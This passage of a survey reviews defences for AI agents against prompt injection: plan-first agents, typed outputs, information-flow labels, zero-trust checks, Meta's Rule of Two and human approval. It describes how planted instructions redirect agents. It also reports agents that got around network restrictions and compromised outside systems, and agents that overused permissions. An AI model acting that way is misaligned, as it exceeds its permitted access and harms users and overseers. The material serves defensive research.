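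Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, avoid the problem by replacing clicks with named operations, such as searching for a product or adding it to a basket. Their agent, Baya, writes a Python program from a description of these operations and tests it on simulated responses before contacting the website. If the program fails on the real site, the planner receives an error message and can revise the program up to three times. The message may include an error such as a missing quantity, but must not include anything written by the site's users.

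Chow and colleagues compared Baya with two ordinary agents on 581 tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites, using three models. On average, Baya completed 77.8 per cent of the tasks, an agent with the same operations and a browser completed 66.7 per cent, and an agent with only a browser completed 55.1 per cent. So planning first improved performance here, perhaps because language models are better at writing one program than at choosing step by step among operations and clicks. Baya's advantage over the better of the two ordinary agents depended heavily on the model. It was 22.9 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only 2.4 with GPT-5.6 Luna.

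On a separate set of 84 attacks, Baya never took a step towards the attacker's goal. The agent with both kinds of access did so in 16.2 per cent of cases, and the agent with only a browser did so in 25.5 per cent. But neither agent completed the attacker's goal more than 5.6 per cent of the time with any model on either of the two sites tested.

Baya cost about 70 cents and took 327 seconds per task, roughly twice the price and nearly four times the time of the ordinary agent with the same operations. These averages exclude the work Chow and colleagues did by hand to prepare the operations for each website. The researchers also excluded attacks that affect only the outcome of a task, such as a seller's text that persuades the agent to buy a counterfeit.

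Agents may need a reading model less often than the dual-LLM pattern implies. Of 627 programs that Baya wrote, only 11 called a language model while running. The rest searched, sorted and counted with ordinary code, which doesn't follow instructions planted in the text it processes.

### Planning one action at a time

An agent can also plan in smaller pieces. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) describes an agent that looks at each web page with the untrusted parts hidden and asks a quarantined model about them when necessary. In *Secure-CUA*, Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) also hide untrusted text, and the planner writes a small program for each action. Suppose a shopkeeper asks the agent to copy a customer's review into a product's description field. The planner sees the page's buttons and fields, but only a placeholder for the review.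 It writes a program that names the description field as the destination and lets the review supply only the words to type. After this action, the planner looks at the new page, again with untrusted text hidden, and writes the next program.

Choudhary and colleagues ran 400 WebArena tasks five times with each of three models. Their agent, Secure-CUA, succeeded in 53.55 per cent of runs, compared with 55.12 per cent for an ordinary agent and 13.17 per cent for Foerster and colleagues' system. The comparison with Foerster and colleagues' system is somewhat unfair because it always used the older GPT-5 as its planner, while the other two agents used newer models throughout. Secure-CUA used about 10 per cent more tokens than the ordinary agent and took roughly three times as long.

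None of these runs included an attack. The case for Secure-CUA's security rests on a proof that assumes the system has correctly identified all the untrusted text on every page. Choudhary and colleagues wrote the rules for identifying this text by hand. A website they had not prepared would need its own rules, and if those rules missed a comment box, the planner would read text written by strangers.

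### When the next step is in the text

Secure-CUA can adapt to a page that looks different from what the planner expected, but an agent whose planner never reads untrusted text can't take its next task from that text. Chow and colleagues give the example of a user asking an agent to find an email from their boss and do whatever it says. They classify this as a task that needs replanning, and say that Baya can't support it. They cite an earlier analysis of WebArena that found no tasks of this kind. Ordinary code was enough for 81 per cent of the tasks, and the other 19 per cent needed a model to interpret text but not to choose new actions.

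Li and colleagues found a far less favourable result with AgentDyn, a benchmark they designed around such tasks. Each of its 60 tasks requires the agent to change its plan in response to what it finds, and includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a notice at the checkout that customers must log in first. CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison, while GPT-4o without a defence completed 53.3 per cent. No attack on CaMeL succeeded, but that means little when the agent can't complete the tasks. Dongol makes the same point about his own definition of security, which a monitor could satisfy by refusing every tool call.

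Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require replanning, so results on that benchmark barely revealed this failure. Li and colleagues chose tasks that require replanning, which CaMeL can't do, so its score of zero doesn't mean it would fail at most of what people want from an assistant. The share of real requests that need replanning is somewhere between the shares in the two benchmarks, and probably varies a lot by occupation. A programmer tracking down a fault needs to replan constantly, while someone who pays a known set of bills each month may never need to.

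Xiang and colleagues argue that general-purpose agents will have to revise both their plans and their policies as they work. Even without an attacker, a missing software package can break a fixed plan, and nobody can list in advance every file a programmer will need to open. But when an agent revises its plan, untrusted text can influence the new one. They think a language model will sometimes have to judge whether a change is legitimate, and they want that model to answer only a narrow question about structured information, without seeing the raw text that prompted the change. Where the user's intention is ambiguous, they would have the system ask the user.

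DRIFT, an existing system, gives some idea of the trade-off. It plans in advance and uses another model to decide whether the agent may depart from the plan. On AgentDyn with GPT-4o, it completed 30.0 per cent of the tasks, and 0.8 per cent of attacks succeeded, compared with 37.8 per cent against the undefended agent. DRIFT recovered more than half of the tasks lost with CaMeL, but its protection depends partly on a model's judgment, and with Llama 3.3 70B the attack success rate was 5.9 per cent.

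Chow and colleagues would rather interrupt the user than give up the guarantee. If Baya found a requirement that its program couldn't handle, it would explain the problem and wait for an updated request. For the boss's email, the user would read it and tell the agent which of the tasks to do. The user would keep the authority but would have to do part of the work they wanted to hand over.

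## Limiting what tools and readers may return to fixed types

A planner that sees none of the text its agent retrieves can't base its next step on a bug report or a reply to an invitation, but one that reads the whole text is exposed to any instruction in it. In several designs, a quarantined model reads the text and passes the planner a typed output, a result restricted to a form the developer has declared, such as yes or no, a number within a range, or an item from a fixed list.

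### Form and capacity

It is easy to mistake output with a tidy format for typed output. Programs often exchange results in JSON, a notation that pairs names with values. After reading an email, a quarantined model might return this:

```
{"is_invoice": true, "urgency": 3, "comment": "Payment is due on Friday."}
```

The first field can hold only true or false. The second can hold only a whole number from 1 to 5, if the developer has set that range. The third, the comment, can hold any text. Software can check that the comment is a string of characters, but an instruction planted in the email would pass that check too. A privileged model that reads the comment is therefore exposed to the email's author almost as much as if it had read the email itself.

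The value `true` can't carry a new instruction because its whole meaning comes from the question. The email's author may influence whether the answer is true or false, but can't add text to it. The same goes for an item from a fixed list, since the developer wrote every item. Ordinary software can enforce the declared form without recognising malicious text, either by rejecting any answer that doesn't fit or by using constrained decoding, which blocks each token that would break the form as the model writes.

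An answer chosen from *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits of information, so two options carry at most one bit and eight carry at most three. Free text can carry far more. Even a 30-character name made up of letters, digits and underscores can carry nearly 180 bits.

In a published design, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a coding agent should see outside documentation only as formal descriptions of the operations a program offers, with each name limited to 30 characters. They think an injection is unlikely to get through a strict enough format. Willison doubted that 30 characters was short enough, because a creative attacker might fit a harmful instruction into a name.

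Capacity also adds up across values, so ten choices among eight options carry 30 bits in total. A whole number with no maximum has unlimited capacity. A developer who wants a firm limit therefore has to cap the length of lists and the size of numbers. These caps limit the attacker's influence but not the damage it can cause. If a single yes or no determines whether a payment goes out, an attacker can trigger the payment by controlling that one bit.

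### A separate reader for each document

The simplest published use of typed outputs is the map-reduce pattern, named after a method of splitting a large computation among many machines. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an agent to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. The agent starts a separate model for each file. Each model reads only that file and answers yes or no to whether it is an invoice. The agent then emails the files marked yes.

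A malicious file can cause the model to mark it as an invoice, but its author could also have done that by making it look like one. It can't make the agent open other files or write to another address. This protection depends on reading each file separately as well as on limiting the answer to yes or no. If one model read all the files together, a single file could change the answers for the rest. The model that writes the final email also has to attach the files without reading them, or the planted text would reach it.

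The same pattern suits product reviews. A separate model reads each review and records whether it supports a few fixed statements, such as that the product is easy to use. Ordinary code then adds up the results, so an instruction planted in a review of one toaster can't lower the score of another. But somebody has to choose the statements first, and a shopper who knows little about toasters may leave out the one that matters. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having a model propose the statements.

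### Three agents that pass on only numbers and choices

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types*, built the idea into agents that do more than sort documents. The quarantined agent can pass only four types of data to the privileged one: whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values, and items from a list the developer has written. A result may combine several of these. Free text must stay in variables that the privileged agent can use but not read, as in the dual-LLM pattern.

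Their shopping agent has to buy a product that matches a request, and product pages contain reviews by strangers. The quarantined agent reads each review and returns two whole numbers that rate how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The privileged agent receives the median of each rating and the number of reviews. Suppose five reviews would score 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9, and a planted instruction changes one of the 8s to 0. The median remains 8, while the average would fall from 8 to 6.4. The method assumes that most of a product's reviews are honest, so it offers less protection when a product has only one or two reviews.

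The calendar agent arranges a meeting by email. The quarantined agent reads the other person's replies and turns them into a list of one-hour slots in a given week. Each slot carries about six bits of information. The privileged agent compares the slots with the user's private calendar and either proposes new times or adds the meeting. Since the privileged agent never reads the replies, any request in them for the user's other appointments can't reach it.

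Fixing a bug is harder to reduce to types. Anyone can write a bug report on a public software project, so the quarantined agent reads the report and investigates a copy of the code. It returns the kind of bug, the likely difficulty of the fix and a list of suspicious passages in the code. For each passage, it gives a file number, the first and last line numbers, and one of eight roles, such as the suspected source of the bug. The software then looks up the file's name by its number in a table made before the run.

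A planner that has seen only this result and a clean copy of the code then writes three possible plans in ordinary English. Another model, which has read the bug report, compares the plans and returns the number of the best one, so a model exposed to hostile text helps choose the plan but can't write any of it. The privileged agent receives that plan and fixes the code in another clean copy.

The table gives the results in per cent. The first two agents ran on GPT-4o and the bug-fixing agent ran on GPT-5.2.

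| Agent | Tasks completed, ordinary design | Tasks completed, restricted types | Attacks successful, ordinary design | Attacks successful, restricted types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8 | 22.4 | 31.7 | 0.0 |
| Calendar | 90.0 | 91.0 | 63.0 | 0.0 |
| Bug fixing | 68.3 | 45.0 | 98.9 | 0.0 |

Jacob and colleagues attribute the zeros to the design and ran the attacks to confirm that the software worked as intended. Each test used one fixed attack, but the same restriction would have applied to a more inventive instruction. The restriction had no measurable drawback for shopping and calendars.

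The bug-fixing agent lost about a third of its successes. Jacob and colleagues blame the bug reports, which explain much of the problem in prose. If a report complains that a function returns dates in the wrong format, the quarantined agent can point to the function and select "incorrect return value" from its list, but it cannot pass on which format is right. They argue that a score of 45 per cent is still useful, and compare it with the 48 per cent that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored without a defence.

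### Labels that include a type

Jacob and colleagues fix which types may pass when they design an agent, whereas Microsoft's FIDES makes that decision during the task, using labels attached to each value. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) give each value an integrity label, which records whether it is trusted, and a confidentiality label, which can list the people allowed to read it. A value derived from several others is untrusted if any of them is, and only people allowed to read all of them may read it.

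Microsoft's *Information-flow control* illustrates the second rule with a user called Alex, who asks an agent to answer some email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco has written to ask about them. A reply that draws on both emails has the label

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

so the agent may not send it to Marco without asking. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, both labels would have included him and the reply could go out.

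The strictest integrity rule allows a consequential tool call only if the call and all its inputs are trusted. Under it, an ordinary agent that reads one email from a stranger can do little else, because everything in its context window now counts as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by putting untrusted results in variables and showing the planner only the trusted parts. A developer can also relax the rule for particular inputs, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted text in the message body.

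Costa and colleagues then add the type to the label. They rank types by capacity, with a yes or no at the bottom, a choice from a list above it and free text at the top. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and to create a calendar event if there is one:

1. The planner fetches the emails, and FIDES stores their text in variables.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model whether any of them requests a meeting, and allows only yes or no.
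3. The planner reads the answer.
4. If the answer is yes, the planner has the quarantined model extract the details into a new variable, which the planner doesn't read.
5. The planner creates the event from that variable.

The answer in step 3 comes from untrusted text, so the strictest rule would block step 5. A policy that considers type can allow it because strangers have influenced the planner's decision by at most one bit. Costa and colleagues say a Boolean (a yes-or-no value) is "unlikely" to lead to an injection, while Jacob and colleagues claim that their types make injection impossible. The second claim holds if injection means putting a new instruction in front of the planner. But the sender still influences whether an event appears in the calendar and, through the variable, what the event contains.

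Costa and colleagues also suggest letting the quarantined model choose from a list of tasks, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding an email. Planted text can't add a task to the list, but it can change which one the model selects. A developer should therefore include only tasks the user could tolerate the agent doing by mistake, and forwarding an email may not qualify.

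The labels also leave a small gap in confidentiality. They restrict where private data goes, but someone who can see the agent's actions may infer private information from them. If the agent creates a public event only when a private record contains a yes, anyone who sees the event learns the answer. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because a stricter guarantee would stop the agent from taking almost any publicly visible action after reading something private.

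### FIDES in tests and products

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. Without policies, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES, whose planner could still choose to read an untrusted variable. With policies, no attack succeeded against either agent after the researchers excluded cases that the benchmark had scored wrongly or that the policies deliberately allowed. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

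| Environment | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 50.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 65.0 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 63.8 | 47.6 |

Policies alone were enough to stop the attacks, and FIDES helped by completing tasks that the policies would otherwise have blocked. Its completion rate was on average 8 percentage points higher than that of the ordinary agent with policies. The lead was 16 points with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model that handled the variables better. FIDES did worse on travel tasks, where the policies seldom hindered the ordinary agent and GPT-4o often misused the variables.

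These results don't show how well typed outputs work, because Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of the agent they tested, considering it unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks. It would matter most for tasks in which the right actions depend on what the agent reads. By their count, these make up 5 per cent of the workspace tasks and 10 per cent of the travel tasks, but over 40 per cent in banking and Slack. A short list of types would not be enough for some of these, such as the banking tasks that require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

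Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES as an experimental part of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for developers. By default, FIDES hides untrusted results from the main model, but it treats a tool as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label it, a weakness it shares with spotlighting. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead, which would be closer to zero trust. It has also added labels to experimental versions of its GitHub tools. Microsoft lists constrained decoding of untrusted data as future work.

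### Filtering and separation in résumé screening

A résumé-screening system has to read a document written by the person it is assessing. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) compared two ways of protecting such a system. One filters the résumé by removing hidden text, cleaning up unusual characters and deleting phrases that look like instructions. The other, which Barach calls channel separation, removes any copies of the delimiters from the résumé and then delimits it.

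Barach generated 104 artificial résumés and planted instructions in 72 of them. All 72 attacks succeeded against the undefended system. Twelve (16.7 per cent) succeeded when the three filters were used together, and none succeeded when separation was used alone.

The zero is very weak evidence about real screening systems. Barach's screener was a simple program used in place of a language model, and it was written to follow instructions outside the delimiters and ignore any inside them, so separation was certain to succeed. Barach acknowledges this and warns against reading the figure as a prediction. Real models ignore instructions inside delimiters less reliably, as the 2026 tests of spotlighting showed.

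Delimiters also don't turn the résumé into a typed output, because the screener still reads all of the candidate's text. The filtering result is more informative because it shows that attacks can survive filters designed to catch them. However, Barach wrote both the filters and the attacks.

### Valid values that are false

In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined about 200,000 résumés collected by the recruitment company hireEZ. About 1 per cent contained hidden injections, and more than 90 per cent of those used no explicit instruction. Neither filtering for instructions nor separation addresses injections of this kind. According to Barach, the same research found that invented qualifications could work more reliably than instructions, because many systems extract facts such as years of experience before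 they score a candidate.

Typed outputs don't catch a job candidate's false claims. If a candidate with two years of experience claims twelve, the number 12 is still a valid answer. Barach's cleaning step removes invented qualifications that the candidate has hidden but keeps visible ones, which he treats as a matter for verification.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues partly defend typed outputs in this situation. They argue that if a separate model scores each résumé, a malicious candidate can raise their own score but can't discredit anyone else, and could have raised it anyway by submitting an impressive résumé. This is a reasonable argument about rankings, but a planted instruction is harder to catch than a false claim in the résumé. It might make the quarantined model report twelve years of experience when the visible text lists two, so an employer reading the résumé would find no false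 claim to question. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest showing the user which passage each value came from, which would at least expose that mismatch.

The assistant sending Bob's document has the same problem. Suppose the quarantined model has to identify the document by its number in a list of the user's files, and Bob by his number in the user's contacts. A stranger's address then couldn't reach the tool call, because it isn't in the contacts. But someone who edited the meeting notes could still make the model return the number of the wrong file or contact. With 1,000 files and 200 contacts, the model's answer carries less than 18 bits of information, but only one of the 200,000 valid answers is what the user wants.

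Zero trust has a similar limit, because permission to open an employee's record doesn't show that the salary in it is correct. Like a policy enforcement point, a type check between the two models examines every message and blocks any that don't conform. Past the check, the planner is still in an implicit trust zone and acts on whatever number it receives. Confirming the number requires a second source, such as a former employer, or a calculation like the median that a few false values can't easily distort.

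### Tasks that need words

People often ask agents for free text, such as a summary, a reply or a piece of code. An agent can keep untrusted text in a variable and deliver it unread, but then it can't use the text's contents to make decisions. Jacob and colleagues' calendar agent stores the description and location of a meeting this way. If the other person proposes an office an hour away, the agent can copy the address into the calendar, but won't allow for the journey when it schedules the meeting.

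Fixed types work best when the possible answers are few and well understood. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose that a medical chatbot pass on a patient's symptoms as a structured record with no free text. They expect the chatbot to keep most of its usefulness if symptoms fit a rigid format. A patient with an unusual complaint might find no suitable entry.

Someone must also choose the types before the agent sees the text. Jacob and colleagues tried out their bug-fixing design on 52 reports kept separate from the final test, and needed considerable testing to decide what the quarantined agent should return. They hope later research will automate this work. Even with well-chosen types, a planner receives only the information that it or the developer specified in advance.

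Fixed types help general-purpose assistants the least. To handle the boss's email in Chow and colleagues' example, the developer would have to list everything a boss might ask for. A short list would leave out most requests, but each action added to it would also be available to anyone who could write or alter such an email.

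## Checking each action outside the model

Typed outputs are hard to design for an assistant that must handle any request. Developers can instead let the model read freely and have software outside the model check each tool call before it runs. CaMeL and FIDES include such checks in larger designs, but developers can also add them to an ordinary single-model agent.

### Treating the model as compromised

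Zero trust assumes that an attacker is already inside the network. The equivalent for an agent is to assume that someone has planted text in the context window and that the model is already following it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* bases its approach on this assumption. A reference monitor, a component outside the model, checks every requested action against a policy and permits or rejects it. It therefore serves as both the policy decision point and the policy enforcement point. The policy comes from an authorised user, administrator or developer, and nothing the model reads can extend it. The same check applies whether a bad request results from planted text, an ordinary mistake or a goal that nobody gave the model.

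The monitor must cover every route to a protected resource. During internal tests with some safeguards switched off, OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without an outside attacker directing them. According to the paper, the restrictions covered the agents' direct connections but not a shared service that could make connections for them.

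Some researchers conclude that no outside check will contain a sufficiently capable model. The paper argues that this check was incomplete, and that engineers can inspect an explicit policy and tighten it without losing earlier protections. This is a fair defence of the principle but less reassuring about practice, because OpenAI still missed a route despite having far more expertise than most organisations that will deploy agents.

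In *Designing Prompt Injection-Resilient LLMs* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, similarly advises companies to treat a model's output like any request from outside and to check authorisation again before the output triggers an action. The Alliance considers eliminating prompt injection unrealistic and wants to make it "boring", meaning that an attack may fool the model but achieves very little.

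### One tool call under the tenets

Suppose the assistant has read the meeting notes and requests permission to send Bob a file. The table shows what software could establish about that call.

| Question | Answer for this call | What software can check |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent? | The user's assistant, in its current run | Whether the organisation has registered this agent |
| For which user? | The person who asked it to send the document | Whether that person may read and share the file |
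| Which resource? | One file, going to one address | Whether the file is restricted and the address is in the user's contacts |
| For what task? | Sending Bob one document | Whether the task includes sending mail, and whether a message has already gone out |
| Under which credential? | A temporary one issued for this task | Whether it is genuine, still valid and covers this action |

The question about the user matters because an agent often has wider permissions than the person it is working for. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre and five agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes a company that lets a software-update agent write to files across its devices. An employee without special privileges asks the agent to install a patch and also to clear the firewall logs, and it does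 both. Checking the employee's permissions would prevent this, even though the agent's own permissions allow it.

Three of the NIST tenets apply directly to such a call, and the first is per-session access. An agent's session may run for hours and cover several tasks, so the permission has to be narrower than the session. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes a task token that records a task's purpose and limits. Software exchanges the token for short-lived credentials, each for a particular resource and action. The credential for sending Bob's document can expire once the document has been sent, so the agent can't use it to follow an instruction that enters the context window later.

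Under the tenet on dynamic policy, a decision can depend on circumstances as well as identity. For an agent, what it has already read is one of the most useful circumstances to consider. The software that runs the tools puts that text in the context window, so it can keep a list of the sources. A policy could allow the assistant to write to anyone at the start of a task but only to the user's contacts after it has opened a stranger's web page.

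Strict enforcement means checking authorisation again for each request. The six agencies describe a customer-support agent whose software decides only once, at start-up, what the agent may do. When an attacker later compromises one of the agent's components, the software still relies on its original decision. The agencies recommend a central policy decision point that verifies identity and authorisation for every request. They also recommend issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them.

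None of these checks use the model's reasoning, which planted text might have influenced. But the policy has to use terms that software can apply. "Don't share anything sensitive" is not enough unless somebody has marked the sensitive files. People state their wishes in broad language, while the monitor receives low-level operations, a mismatch that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the semantic gap. The gap is especially wide for an agent that can run commands, because a short command may start a program with many effects.

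Developers sometimes use another model to judge whether an action looks acceptable. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a mode that works this way. *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the judge blocks about 0.4 per cent of harmless commands and misses about 17 per cent of actions that go beyond what the user wanted. The judge is a useful extra layer, and Anthropic recommends it only inside a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. If the judge were the only check, the decision would still depend on a model that hostile text might mislead.

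### Impossible or merely tedious

Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) applies the principle to companies that deploy agents. It recommends permissions for each task, identities based on cryptographic keys, and protection for the agent's stored memory. Its most discussed idea is a test for choosing between controls, which *Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Sets the Right Test* quotes as "does this make the attack impossible, or just tedious?" IDSA, an industry group for digital identity, also treats the test as one of the guide's most valuable ideas in *Enforcing Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Framework*.

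According to the guide, limits on the number of requests, additional steps and text-message codes work mainly by wearing people down, so they lose their value against software that doesn't tire and can make each attempt at almost no cost. The guide therefore prefers removing a capability to slowing down its use. *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* objects that attempts aren't free, because AI companies charge for usage. These charges could deter an attacker who needs thousands of attempts for a small reward, but fewer may be enough. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark of prompt injection, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time on a single attempt. With 100 attempts that adapted to the model, they succeeded 5 to 6 per cent of the time, so by the guide's test, training has made these attacks tedious but not impossible.

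In *Zero risk isn't the job* (2026), Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, gives examples of removing a capability. A company that fears losing its database can remove the delete operation from the agent's tools. An assistant that reads web pages can draft emails but leave sending them to a person. Clinton warns that agents that control a browser or a command line may reach the same operation another way.

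The result of the test can differ between attacks on the same task. If the assistant is allowed to write only to the user's contacts, nobody can make it email a file to a stranger, but the rule doesn't stop it from sending Bob the wrong file.

### Privileges that drop with the reader's source

David C recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. A company wouldn't give an outsider access to its privileged tools, so it shouldn't give that access to a model that is reading the outsider's email.

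Software can apply the rule without judging whether the text is hostile, as long as it can identify who could have written the text. The rule also removes the motive for an attack, because someone who plants an instruction can't make the model do anything they couldn't already do themselves.

If the rule is applied strictly, it stops the assistant from helping Bob. A colleague who can edit the meeting notes can't open the user's private files or send mail in the user's name, so once the assistant has read the notes, it can't either. It could still send a document that the colleague already has permission to share, but most people want an assistant because it can combine their private access with messages from others.

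Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, describes a related mechanism in *The Agent Access Model*. When a specified event occurs during a task, its system removes some of the agent's capabilities, and only a newly authorised task can restore them. If the event were opening the meeting notes, the assistant could read them and report what they contain, but the user would have to authorise a new task before the assistant could send the document.

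### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is less strict. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three and the agent can't start again with a fresh context window, the agent shouldn't work on its own. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer needs another reliable way to check them. Meta offers the rule as a stopgap until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

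The assistant needs all three properties to help Bob, because it reads notes that other people can edit, opens a private drive and sends mail. Meta's discussion of an email assistant suggests three ways to comply. The assistant could skip the notes unless the user trusts everyone who can edit them. It could work without the private drive, but then it couldn't fetch the document. Or it could send mail only when the recipients are trusted or the user has checked the draft.

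Restricting the recipients interferes least with the task, but it doesn't control which file is sent. If Bob is a trusted recipient, the assistant sends the email without asking the user, even if a colleague has changed the notes so that the wrong file is attached. The assistant has followed the Rule of Two, yet the colleague has decided which of the user's private files Bob receives. The privilege-drop rule would have prevented this, but it would also have blocked the ordinary request.

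Meta also accepts agents that read untrusted text and change things, provided that they have no access to private data or sensitive systems. Whether this is safe depends on how broadly the developer interprets "sensitive". An agent with no access to private data could still post something damaging from a company's public account. Meta presents the rule as a way to avoid the worst consequences of prompt injection and tells developers to combine it with least privilege. The rule doesn't address false information in the agent's reply or mistakes the agent makes on its own.

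The rule is still useful early in a design, because a developer can ask its three questions before writing a detailed policy. If the answer to all three is yes, that is a clear sign that the agent needs supervision.

### A permitted call for the wrong reason

An access policy controls what an agent may do, but an authorised agent can make a permitted call for the wrong reason. If someone changes the file name in the notes, the resulting request comes from the same agent, for the same user, under the same credential. Both files belong to the user and Bob is a legitimate recipient, so software that receives only the call can't distinguish the correct request from the corrupted one. When Anthropic announced its guide, it warned that traditional access controls won't prevent agents from misusing legitimate permissions.

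This can happen without an attacker. In an example from OpenAI, an agent that processes invoices finds that a subscription to document-signing software is about to expire. The company permits payments to that supplier, and the price is within the agent's limit. Renewing would help the agent continue its work but would also commit the company to a contract nobody had asked for.

Anthropic encountered the problem in Claude Cowork, its assistant for office work. An outside researcher showed that instructions hidden in a file could make the assistant send a user's files to an outsider through an approved destination. The network filter had checked the destination correctly. Anthropic now assumes that approving a destination permits the use of every function available there, and it also checks the credential sent with the request.

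A check can do better if it also has the history of the task. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies detailed invoice records into a file and then asks to send that file. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary. Only the file's origin shows that sending it would break the user's instruction.

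The monitor records which files the agent made from which others and compares this record with the user's original restrictions. In 120 runs each that contained an attack, two small language models carried out the prohibited action 52 and 58 times without the monitor, and 6 and 7 times when it could block them. With the monitor, the number of ordinary tasks completed out of 120 fell from 104 to 100 for one model and from 110 to 106 for the other.

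In a separate test of violations that depended on earlier steps, the full monitor detected 86.2 per cent, compared with 20.0 per cent without its accumulated record of the task. The tests used prepared scenarios and assumed a complete record, which real tools may not provide. They still show that software can catch some misuse of legitimate permissions without inspecting the model's reasoning, if the user has stated a restriction that the software can compare with the record. The request to send Bob a document contains no restriction that would identify the wrong file.

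### Narrower permissions for each task

One reply to the objection is to give the agent fewer permissions to misuse. OpenAI would let the invoice agent handle routine invoices but require separate approval for a new commitment. The six agencies describe a company that gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker who compromises a minor tool inherits all of that access. If the agent had permission for only one purchase at a time, the attacker would gain much less.

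Checking each action outside the model works well when the unwanted action is different from the task. For example, an assistant that is only allowed to send one message to Bob can't delete the user's mail. But an assistant that needs permission to send Bob a file could still send him the wrong one, so the check works poorly when the wrong action has the same form as the right one.

Someone also has to specify what each task requires. A phone app has a fairly fixed purpose, so its developer can choose permissions in advance, but an agent may receive a new kind of task every few minutes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore proposes translating each request into a formal policy that software can enforce. No existing method guarantees that the translation matches what the user meant, and the paper lists this as an open research problem. In *Anthropic AI Security Framework is a Start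 but Fails to Deliver*, Rosenquist objects that Anthropic's guide applies methods designed for slower and more predictable systems. The objection has some force here, because how well narrow permissions work depends on how accurately someone predicts what the task will need.

It is hard to predict how an agent will use its permissions. Clinton describes an internal agent at Anthropic that investigated faults and could read logs, post messages and draft reports. After the company upgraded the underlying model in November 2025, the agent began asking another agent to write repairs, although its tools and instructions had not changed. Its permission to post messages had become a way to request changes to the company's code. Nobody had foreseen this, but the original limits held because a person still reviewed each repair before it took effect.

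Users don't necessarily write tight policies either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions, went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused each action. Another first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories, including spending money and deleting things.

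The people who wrote rules chose "ask" 114 times out of 140, which postponed most decisions. They then approved 66.8 per cent of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3 per cent in the group that reviewed everything. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the rules determined which actions the first group had to review. But the group with rules also blocked less of the excessive activity overall, by 20.1 percentage points after adjustment. Participants in every group reported a high level of control.

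### Human approval

The user attended the meeting with Bob, so they may know things that the software doesn't and recognise the wrong document from its name. Their approval then provides the second source of information that a check on the call lacks. Approval is much less useful if the user doesn't remember what Bob wanted, or is asked only whether the assistant may send an email.

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the prompt matters. Eighty volunteers, divided equally among four designs, made 960 decisions, and half of the proposed actions were unsafe.

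| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved (%) | Legitimate actions approved (%) | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0 | 91.7 | 16.3 |
| The exact action | 43.3 | 90.0 | 23.4 |
| The action, original instruction and full history | 32.5 | 87.5 | 38.6 |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2 | 85.8 | 33.2 |

Better information clearly helped, but volunteers still approved almost a quarter of unsafe actions under the best design. The difference between the last two designs could be due to chance. When violations depended on several earlier steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests under each of those two designs. The volunteers also knew their job was to review actions. Ordinary users are likely to be less attentive, since they may see hundreds of harmless requests before a dangerous one.

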